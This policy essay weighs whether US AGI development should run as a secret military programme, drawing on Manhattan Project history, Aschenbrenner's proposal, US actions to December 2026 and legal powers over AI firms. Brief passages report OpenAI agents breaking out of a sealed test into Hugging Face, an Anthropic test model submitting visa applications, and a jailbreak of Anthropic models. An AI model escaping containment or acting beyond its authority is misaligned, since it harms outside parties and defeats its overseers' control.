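# Should the race to AGI be run as a secret military programme?

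## The proposal and the wartime programme it copies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The organisations closest to either are a few private developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, known as frontier companies. Each model they produce is essentially a file of numbers, called the model weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model. A very long computation adjusts the weights until the system performs well. This takes a lot of processing power, known as compute, from large numbers of specialised chips, and much of the money in the field is spent on compute.

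Since 2024 some American writers, and one commission that advises Congress, have argued that the United States should build AGI the way it built the atomic bomb. The fullest version of the proposal is a single, secret national effort under military supervision (here called "the programme"), though few advocates want all of these features. Critics answer that AI is a civilian technology, and that secrecy and military command would slow it down or make it more dangerous. The wartime project also had more parts than either side usually mentions.

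### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb effort started slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, urging him to act on the possibility of an atomic weapon. The government set up a committee, and Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, waited months for a grant of $6,000. Roosevelt approved a full bomb programme in October 1941. The Army took it over in the summer of 1942 and that September put Leslie Groves in charge, an engineer officer who had just overseen the building of the Pentagon. Less than three years later, in July 1945, his organisation tested the first bomb in New Mexico, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan. The scientists who had pressed for the programme feared a German bomb, though Germany had decided against a full programme in 1942.

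The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the money of the time. In its peak year it took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, a share that *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, converts into about $100 billion today. More than 90 percent of the money went into making uranium and plutonium fit for a bomb. Roughly 130,000 people worked on the project at its height in 1944. Few of them were physicists, and most built or ran the factories that made the uranium and plutonium, usually without knowing what the factories were for.

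Groves controlled the money, the contracts, the sites and the security rules. One of his first moves was to obtain the power to assign AAA, the highest wartime procurement priority, which let him get scarce materials ahead of other projects. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist from Berkeley, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. The Army had wanted the scientists in uniform, but several objected, and they all stayed civilians, working under a contract held by the University of California. Companies did most of the remaining work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

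So the Army directed a large part of American industry without taking ownership of the companies. It owned the plants, the bomb material and the secrets, and it told each worker only what the job required. Soviet spies got into the programme despite this rule.

### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The idea of repeating the wartime programme had circulated in Silicon Valley for years. It reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to his own note for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His financial interest is a reason to check the dates he gives carefully, but it has no bearing on whether his arguments hold.

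Aschenbrenner models his forecast on the American response to Covid in February and March 2020. Officials in New York were still dismissing the virus, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects most people to ignore AI's growing capabilities in the same way until something frightening happens, such as an AI system helping novices make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems on its own, or investigators finding Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. In his forecast, the mood in Washington turns "somber" around 2026 or 2027. By "late 26/27/28" the project is under way, with a few hundred core researchers in a secure location and a trillion-dollar computing cluster under construction. He expects an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research, to begin in 2028 or 2029,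 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

His proposed organisation is looser than the word "nationalisation" suggests. He thinks the government might put AI researchers on the military payroll, but he expects a smoother arrangement, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The cloud providers, the AI companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the companies would "voluntarily" agree to merge their efforts (the quotation marks are his). He notes that private firms make parts for nuclear weapons but may never hold a finished one, and that by this standard his scheme would be unusually private. Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the bomb, and he deliberately departs from that wartime model by having the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

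He also wants the secrecy to end eventually. Once the dangerous period has passed, the companies would go back to selling civilian products, much as Boeing built military bombers and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Allies would join early, on the model of the secret wartime agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

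Aschenbrenner gives four arguments for the proposal. He relies most on security, which he says is nearly sufficient by itself. He argues that China can already steal the model weights and research secrets of American companies, and that no private firm could prevent this once the Chinese security service made it a top priority. Stopping the theft would require harsh vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work inside facilities built for classified material, and physical protection of the data centres, and only a government can supply some of these. If all of that is right, the state must guard the weights. But the argument for a single merged project also requires that the state could not guard three or four separate companies equally well, and he does not defend that premise at any length.

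Aschenbrenner's argument for government command starts from the claim that superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence. He argues that a chief executive who controlled it might be able to overthrow the government, and would not need his employees' cooperation because AI would have taken over most of their work. He contrasts this with the American government, which has been restrained for a very long time by the constitution, the courts and officers' habit of refusing illegal orders. He writes that the special governance arrangements of AI companies collapsed at their first test, evidently referring to the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. The argument depends heavily on superintelligence being such a powerful weapon. Even if it is, it is unclear whether the existing checks would restrain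 a president who controlled it.

On safety, he worries about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and about competition. Rival companies have commercial reasons to race through an intelligence explosion, whereas a single project with a lead could use part of that lead to proceed cautiously. In his example, the alignment measurements look ambiguous and someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months, but then an intelligence report comes in that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks regulation is too slow for a choice like that and wants a chain of command that can make it. He also admits that he is not confident a government project would make it competently.

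The last argument is about the race with authoritarian states. Pooling the West's scientists and chips would, he says, secure a clear lead over China, protect the data centres from sabotage or attack, and let Washington enforce limits on who else may build superintelligence. This is in tension with the argument about safety, because the months the project spends checking alignment shorten its lead over China. The plan therefore depends on a lead long enough to make those checks and still stay ahead.

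Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim, that the project is coming whether anyone likes it or not, is "not normative, but descriptive." But he also calls the project the only sane option, and reasons that if a government project is inevitable, an earlier one is better because officials would have time to fix security and build a working merged laboratory. That reasoning turns his forecast into advice, and it works only if the project is literally inevitable. If it is merely likely, starting early could create a project that would otherwise never have happened, and the four arguments would have to justify it on their own.

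### The forecast against events to December 2026

In 2024 Aschenbrenner named autonomous hacking as the sort of shock that would wake Washington up. Something very close to that happened in July 2026, about when he expected it. A swarm of more than a thousand OpenAI agents, running in what was supposed to be a sealed test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026).

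Washington's response has looked different from his. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, then signed a voluntary accord on model safety with the leading AI executives on the 29th, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding safety bills. The companies promised internal control teams, outside auditors and an independent oversight committee. After a further meeting with the government, they committed to having the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and the committee sitting by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, 2026).

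The nearest thing to a new command is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in October. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not superintelligence as defined above.) Putting an intelligence chief in charge resembles Aschenbrenner's national security state, but the force's brief is very different from Groves's. It includes reaching out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect the technology from foreign states and criminals. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super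 Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Something like the expected spy scandal has also happened. The New York Times reported in October that US intelligence officials regarded a businesswoman close to the head of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, as a Chinese intelligence asset. Lawmakers of both parties responded by pushing for investigations and tighter controls on chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats who won both chambers of Congress in November have promised oversight of the AI companies, but the roundup mentions nobody preparing to appropriate trillions of dollars.

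Alarm has also pushed people in directions that Aschenbrenner did not foresee. Common Dreams reports in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving". The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, does want the state to take over, but his aim is to take a weapon of mass destruction away from "oligarchs".

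The forecast has not failed, because its window runs from late 2026 to the end of 2028. A secret programme would also be designed to leave few public traces, so their absence is weaker evidence than usual, although it would be hard to merge several famous companies and build a trillion-dollar cluster without anyone noticing. The record does undercut the part of his story in which a frightening demonstration leads automatically to a government project. The demonstration came, and it was followed by an agreement that the companies would hire auditors.

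### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, an official body backed the proposal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China, sent its 2024 report to the leaders of both chambers on 19 November. The commission advises Congress but cannot legislate. The first item in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) is that Congress should create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

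The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and add that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first description fits the usual sense of AGI, but the second describes something close to superintelligence. A government racing to acquire AGI needs to know which of the two counts as success.

Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies "and others". It would also direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which requires suppliers to put rated government orders ahead of ordinary customers' orders. DX is the higher of two grades, and the Pentagon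 keeps it for a handful of programmes such as nuclear missiles and missile submarines. It is the modern counterpart of Groves's AAA rating. Orders of chips, transformers and generators for a DX-rated AI data centre would have the same priority as orders for a missile submarine.

The commissioners proposed a procurement scheme that copies only the Manhattan Project's funding, long contracts and first call on supplies. They asked for no secrecy measures, such as classifying research, vetting staff or guarding model weights. They named nobody to command the effort and gave the secretary of defense only the job of assigning the rating. They did not propose merging any companies. The recommendation also includes no safety tests that a system must pass, no condition under which the race should slow, and no budget. It contains nothing to address Aschenbrenner's worries about Chinese theft or chief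 executives with too much power.

The case for urgency is also weaker than the programme's name implies. In the chapter containing the recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commissioners find that the United States leads in AI models and total compute, though China is advancing fast. They list "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system" among China's handicaps, a page or so before recommending a state-directed programme for the United States. They also credit Chinese state support with successes in some industries, but they do not explain why AGI should resemble those industries.

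Congress did not act quickly on the proposal. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners the following February, contrasted their proposal with an administration and Congress that wanted to beat China but leave the AI industry largely alone. The Commission's own top recommendation in its 2025 report was a new federal body for economic statecraft, as The Tribune reported in *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites both the commissioners and Aschenbrenner. Its team spent twelve months working out how to set up and secure such a project, the harder parts that the commissioners had skipped. The team believes Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company already.

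### The civilian picture

Opponents have a different idea of what AI is. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an essay against nuclear analogies in AI policy, notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity and the Industrial Revolution. On that comparison, AI is a source of economic growth that companies should build, sell and improve with their customers. A writer in Mint calls the bomb project and AI development "polar opposites", pointing out that the government began the bomb project, ran it from start to finish and understood exactly what it was making. Private companies built modern AI and sell it to the public. People who see AI this way do discuss state ownership, but as a question of who shares in the wealth, which is how the Congressional Research Service treats it in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Adam Thierer of the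 R Street Institute regards even state ownership for that purpose as an old mistake in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for the government to manage the new technology centrally or own it outright, in the name of safety, security, jobs or sharing the wealth, and he thinks Americans should reject the call this time.

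## What state control would consist of

The programme combines at least five policies. It would merge the leading AGI efforts into one, keep the work secret, put the military in charge, give the state ownership, and prioritise speed. Thierer rejects government control of AI as if it were a single policy. Someone who accepts one of Aschenbrenner's arguments, such as the one about spies, need not accept all five.

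### Features that come apart

American history has examples of most of these features without the others. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and NASA, a civilian agency, ran the whole effort. Apollo was centralised and urgent, but largely open. NASA announced its flights in advance and broadcast the landing live.

The F-117 stealth aircraft was developed in nearly the opposite way. In 1976 the Pentagon's research agency held a competition for a plane that radar could barely see, and Lockheed beat Northrop. Lockheed then built the F-117 so secretly that the Air Force flew it for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed. The military set the requirements and the security rules, but Lockheed remained a private company, and Northrop went on to build the stealth bomber. The government kept two rival companies working on one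 of its most sensitive technologies, without merging them to protect the secrets. However, Lockheed had one customer for the F-117, whereas frontier AI companies sell their models to the public, and it is harder to hide a product that millions of people use.

Military sponsorship does not require secrecy. From 1969 the Defense Department paid for ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew, and the engineers who designed it published their technical standards openly. State ownership does not require military control. In 1946 Congress gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's bomb material, and the commission took over the weapons work from the Army in January 1947. The work stayed secret and state-owned, but civilians ran it. The state can also own part of a company without running it. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth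 of Intel, the chipmaker, and agreed to vote its shares with Intel's board on most matters.

Speed is the easiest feature to get without the others. Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines in 2020, had a four-star general as its chief operating officer, but it paid several rival drug companies at once without merging them.

### From contracts to seizure

Control also comes in degrees. In rough order of severity, the government can buy from AI companies, impose security requirements on them, put its orders ahead of other customers', test their models with the power to block release, supervise the companies in a consortium, force them to merge, or take them over. Each step needs a different legal power, and American law gives the government much more power to take the mild steps than the severe ones.

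The Pentagon needs almost nothing new to buy AI. It can use ordinary procurement rules or the looser agreements that Congress allows for prototypes. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A contract gives the government only what the company has agreed to sell. The company can refuse or insist on limits to how the military uses its models, and the government can then buy from another company.

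Most security requirements are conditions of contracts. A company needs a clearance for its site, which means vetted staff, inspections, and limits on foreign ownership, only if it wants classified work. Even then, it can keep its main research, and the weights of the models it sells to the public, outside the cleared area. This is a serious gap if the aim is to stop China stealing those weights. Congress could close it by passing a law that imposes security rules on every frontier company, as it has done for nuclear power plants.

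The government issues priority orders, such as those under the DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI, under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. A company must normally accept such an order for anything it already supplies, at its usual price. Using these orders to supply a data centre faster would not let the government decide which models the owner trained there. Officials have also used the act to demand information. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results, under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of the act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

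A power to block release would be a much bigger step. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, but no federal statute gives any agency the same authority over AI models. An order Trump signed in June 2026 set up testing without that authority. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, works with the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency on a secret benchmark, and uses it to decide whether a new model counts as a frontier model. Companies join the scheme voluntarily, although heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls them "voluntold". In the order (Federal Register, 2026), Trump promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector".

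On 12 June his administration's Commerce Department nevertheless put export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced systems. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use them. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer in response. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) traces the ban to a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon had found, according to CNN. Anthropic said that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The department restored access for selected organisations two weeks later and lifted the controls on 30 June.

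Anthropic made concessions in return. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the company had agreed to work with the government on releases of "future models" and to report malicious activity. The White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI complied. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the idea of extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

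So the government can stop a release in practice, at least for a while. But it relied on export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, so a company able to check every user's nationality could perhaps have gone on serving Americans. Whether such controls are constitutional is also unsettled. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code abroad was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could settle the point. A company that wanted to publish its model weights could make the same argument.

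In a supervised consortium, companies stay separate but pool some of their work under government supervision. This is roughly where Aschenbrenner's joint venture would begin. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, since rivals who agree on what to build and when may be breaking it. Under the Defense Production Act, however, companies that cooperate through a government-approved voluntary agreement have a defence against antitrust suits for what they do within it. One precedent is Sematech, a joint research centre that fourteen American chip companies set up in 1987 to improve their manufacturing against Japanese competition. The Defense Department paid about half the budget, and the companies shared the research while still competing in chips. A consortium like this can pool safety research or security, but its members can leave, and they keep their best products to themselves.

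Congress would have to pass a statute to force AI companies to merge, because antitrust officials can go to court to stop a merger but have no power to order one. Congress has done something similar once, in the 1970s, when it moved the lines of several bankrupt railways in the north-east, including Penn Central, into a new company called Conrail. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1974 because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall in what they received, and Penn Central's estate eventually settled for about $2.1 billion. Merging thriving AI companies would be much harder than merging bankrupt railways. A statute could transfer the companies' shares and machines, but researchers could resign, and some of the important ones work in London or Paris.

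There is a famous precedent against nationalisation. In April 1952, during the Korean War and with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the President had made law, which only Congress may do, and that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will.

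A president who seized a frontier company by executive order would meet the same objection. He would look first for a statute authorising the seizure, but not much is available. The Defense Production Act once let the President requisition property, but Truman's lawyers called that power too cumbersome for the emergency, and Congress let it lapse in 1953. A clause in the military draft law still lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress wrote it for factories that make goods, and it is far from clear that it covers a company that trains AI models.

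*Youngstown* restrains a president acting alone, but does not stop Congress from authorising a seizure. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways under a law that Congress had passed the year before, and the government ran them until 1920. The *Youngstown* ruling also came eight weeks after Truman's order. The steel companies got their mills back largely unchanged, but officials who held a frontier company for eight weeks could copy its weights. A judge would struggle to check that they had deleted every copy, so even an unlawful seizure could achieve much of what the government wanted.

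The government must also pay, because the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use "without just compensation", which usually means the market price. This applies to temporary control too. After the Army took over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owners should be paid for the customers they had lost as well as for the use of the building. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so model weights and training methods probably are too. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $500 billion in October 2025. Only Congress can appropriate that much money, which gives it a second veto over any takeover.

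### Where the United States stood in December 2026

The US government buys AI, attaches security conditions to some of what it buys, and has blocked two models for eighteen days. It has also created several bodies and projects whose names suggest it does much more, but none of them builds AGI.

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), that calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison extends only to urgency and ambition. The mission's purpose is to apply AI to science, and the order does not mention AGI. The Energy Department, which inherited the wartime laboratories, is to join its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, train specialised models on the data, and build AI agents that propose and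 test hypotheses. The order gave the secretary of energy 60 days to list at least twenty problems to tackle, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

The order gives the secretary far less power than Groves had. He can direct his own department's laboratories and machines, but universities and companies join by agreement. Those that join must accept vetting, cybersecurity standards, and the rules on classified and export-controlled material. These security requirements are contractual, so a company can avoid them by not joining. The mission also depends on money from Congress, and Trump set no budget for it, as Scientific American noted when he signed the order.

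The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 gives the government even less power to command. Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it. Besides the internal teams, auditors and board committees, the executives promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and to make sure the models do not break into other people's systems. The government appoints no auditor and the accord sets no single test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*; the companies will work out the standards in regular meetings among themselves. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but nobody can sue over it, and a company that walked away would risk only embarrassment and the President's anger. His anger may be the more serious risk after what happened to Anthropic in June.

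The "Super Intelligence Force" has more senior members but hardly more power. Clayton chairs it, and his vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times. The group first met on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days to report to Trump. The report is due on 12 February 2027 if the 120 days run from that meeting, or on 1 February if they run from Trump's announcement on 4 October.

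At the meeting the Force's leaders agreed to commission a study of AI's risks from the President's science advisers. They discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Michael is to design a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. Such reporting is not yet a legal duty, but the charter has the group consider making it one. The leaders have nonetheless told companies that they will not tolerate late notification, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. An Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications prompted the warning.

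That threat relies on powers that belong to other bodies. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Kupor wants the government to be able to check companies' safety claims itself, but that he also pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility as ways to hold developers to account. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Because Trump created the Force on his own authority, its members can use only the powers that Congress has already given their separate agencies. Clayton's agencies can hunt for spies and study foreign AI, for example, but he cannot tell OpenAI what to train.

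The Justice Department's task force has the strongest enforcement powers of any of these bodies, because its members include prosecutors and the FBI. Its job is to coordinate cases against those who unlawfully misuse AI, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It can prosecute a company that breaks the law, but it cannot order one to slow down, share its weights or merge.

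The Pentagon's "Super Intelligence Office" is the former Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, whose new name was announced on 13 November. *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the press release, which mentions no new powers. The office brings AI into the armed forces, mostly by buying it. In 2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It can set terms for what it buys and help decide how the military uses it, but it has no authority over a company's other work. Foreign readers who see only the name could easily mistake the office for a superintelligence laboratory.

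### What forecasters expected

When the Pentagon office was the only one of these bodies that existed, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, held a workshop on how far the government would go. The economist Sebastien Laye described it in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). Six professional forecasters and five experts on AI policy took part. The organisers asked about the government's role in developing what they called AIR-10, an automated AI researcher good enough to fit ten years of progress into one. AIR-10 is easier to define than AGI and would probably arrive earlier, at about the point where an intelligence explosion would begin.

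The participants disagreed about what the government ought to do. They saw advantages in government funding and coordination, particularly against China, but doubted that Washington could manage the work directly, because there are few specialists and they already work for private companies. They also worried that those companies could not keep out foreign spies, and thought the government's clearest role was to help with security. On the scale above, their expectations fall at contracts and security requirements, well short of a merger.

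Laye's conclusion that the exercise "confirmed" that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible is too strong. The doubts of eleven people are some evidence about what a government is likely to do, but much weaker evidence about what it could do if it were determined to. Laye also gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell whether the group thought the programme a remote possibility or merely less likely than not. The forecast has held up well so far, but the participants were judging an administration that wanted to leave the industry alone, and within a year that administration had shut off a company's two best models because of a jailbreak.

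## Whether advanced AI is a weapon or a general-purpose technology

When the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's best models in June 2026, it used the kind of controls it also puts on advanced chips and precision machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses. Supporters of a secret military programme think the most capable AI will be mainly military, at least at first. They argue that advanced AI will give decisive military power to whoever controls it, that in a democracy such power belongs under the command of the elected government, and that the government must therefore build advanced AI.

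Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claims about AI's military power. He predicts in Situational Awareness that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of months could decide a war. He expects hacking beyond any human's ability, stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear missiles before it fired them, and new biological weapons. He concludes that AGI is "more like nukes than the internet". Almost all of this concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built. The evidence from 2026 comes from much weaker systems, so it can show that AI is moving in the direction he predicts, but not that it will get there.

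### From commanding a weapon to building one

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks private citizens should command decisive weapons. Gibbons shares Aschenbrenner's worry about company heads, and adds that nobody elected them and they answer to investors. But her remedy is oversight and rules that bind every developer, with the companies still building the models.

Democracies also tolerate more private control over military power than Aschenbrenner suggests. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, since 2022. That year, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage for an attack on Russian ships near Crimea. In 2023 the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine under its own contract, but it did not try to take over SpaceX. An advocate of the programme can fairly answer that superintelligence, unlike a communications network, might be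 able to overthrow a government.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if advanced AI is a weapon, it should be built in a secret military programme. The US government commands its weapons but builds very few of them. Lockheed built the stealth fighter, for example, and the Air Force decided where it flew. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* argues that nuclear weapons are outliers because governments oversee far more of their supply chain than they do for other arms. Every modern army depends on electricity, but armies buy it openly and keep secret only the last few steps, where it goes into a weapon.

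The argument that the government should command the system supports government construction only if whoever finishes building it already has the weapon. Lockheed cannot use a stealth fighter without bombs, tankers and air bases, but on Aschenbrenner's account, a company that had trained a superintelligence would have everything it needed on the day training ended. If he is right, officials would need control of the system before that day, but they would not have to build it themselves. DuPont ran the wartime reactors while the government owned the plutonium, and a company could similarly train a model in a guarded facility while the government held the weights. This is close to the joint venture Aschenbrenner describes, and it does not require rival companies to merge.

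### How AI differs from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. It lists the usual objections to the comparison: nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military hardware, while AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private developers. Some of these differences weaken the argument that AI is a weapon more than others do.

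A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and track. AI has no ingredient quite like these, but AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* identifies advanced chips as the nearest equivalent, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their production and relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. However, smugglers have already moved advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Chips will therefore probably be harder to control than uranium, though a developer still needs a great many of them to train a leading model.

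A bigger difference is that AI models are easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A stolen design for the first plutonium bomb was of use only to a state willing to spend years building reactors, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) similarly contrasts fission's rare materials with models that spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Railways spread widely but were not destructive, while nuclear technology is destructive but has stayed fairly secure under government control. AI could be both widespread and destructive, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025).

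Because model weights can be copied, advocates of the programme want them guarded as carefully as warheads. This also makes a single lapse far more damaging than the loss of one warhead, which an army would notice. A thief who takes a model can copy it any number of times, and the owner, who still has the original, may never find out.

Governments can count missiles but cannot count AI capability, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that rivals are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead. Having even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI, like engines or aircraft carriers, becomes more valuable as it performs better. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might also transform the position of any country that has it, but calls it "an ambiguous and unproven concept". That is fair, but it does not refute Aschenbrenner,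 whose argument is about superintelligence. It does mean that he cannot support his case by pointing to the military value of today's models.

AI and nuclear weapons also have different owners. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on AI policy in the White House, observe in Foreign Affairs that nuclear weapons, space travel, stealth and the internet came from government programmes or relied heavily on government support, whereas AI has had very little. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks this is the main difference between AI and the Manhattan Project, and cites a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market.

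Gibbons contrasts what the Pentagon calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control, with the practice of AI companies, which make their money by spreading their models as widely and quickly as they can. Companies chose that business model, though, and a state project could choose differently, so an advocate of the programme could quote her in its favour. Her example of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July is harder to use that way. Soldiers guarding a nuclear warhead only have to keep people out, but OpenAI also had to contain its agents, which found a weakness in the test environment and got onto the internet. A state laboratory would have the same problem containing its agents.

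### The missing Trinity test

Everyone who saw Trinity, the Manhattan Project's first test explosion, knew that the project had worked. Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that AGI has no equivalent test, because researchers do not agree on what would count as general intelligence or how to test for it. They add that the bomb-makers started with about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics and a clearly defined engineering problem, which was to pack enough of the right kind of atom into a small enough space.

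Some of what Martin and Halina wrote in 2019 is now out of date. They thought it would be hard to raise sums on the scale of the Manhattan Project for AI in peacetime, but private companies have since spent far more. They also doubted that a crash programme could work without an understanding of the principles of intelligence, but companies have made a great deal of progress without one, mainly by training larger models on more data and compute. Their point about testing has held up better. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the vagueness of AGI helps people raise money, because nobody can check a promise to build something undefined. The U.S.-China Commission's recommendation has the same problem, since it describes AGI in two incompatible ways.

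A state programme could partly avoid this problem by aiming for something measurable, such as the automated AI researcher in the 2025 forecasting workshop. But it would then be racing for automated research and hoping that AGI or superintelligence followed. It would also have no single moment at which it could tell Congress it had finished.

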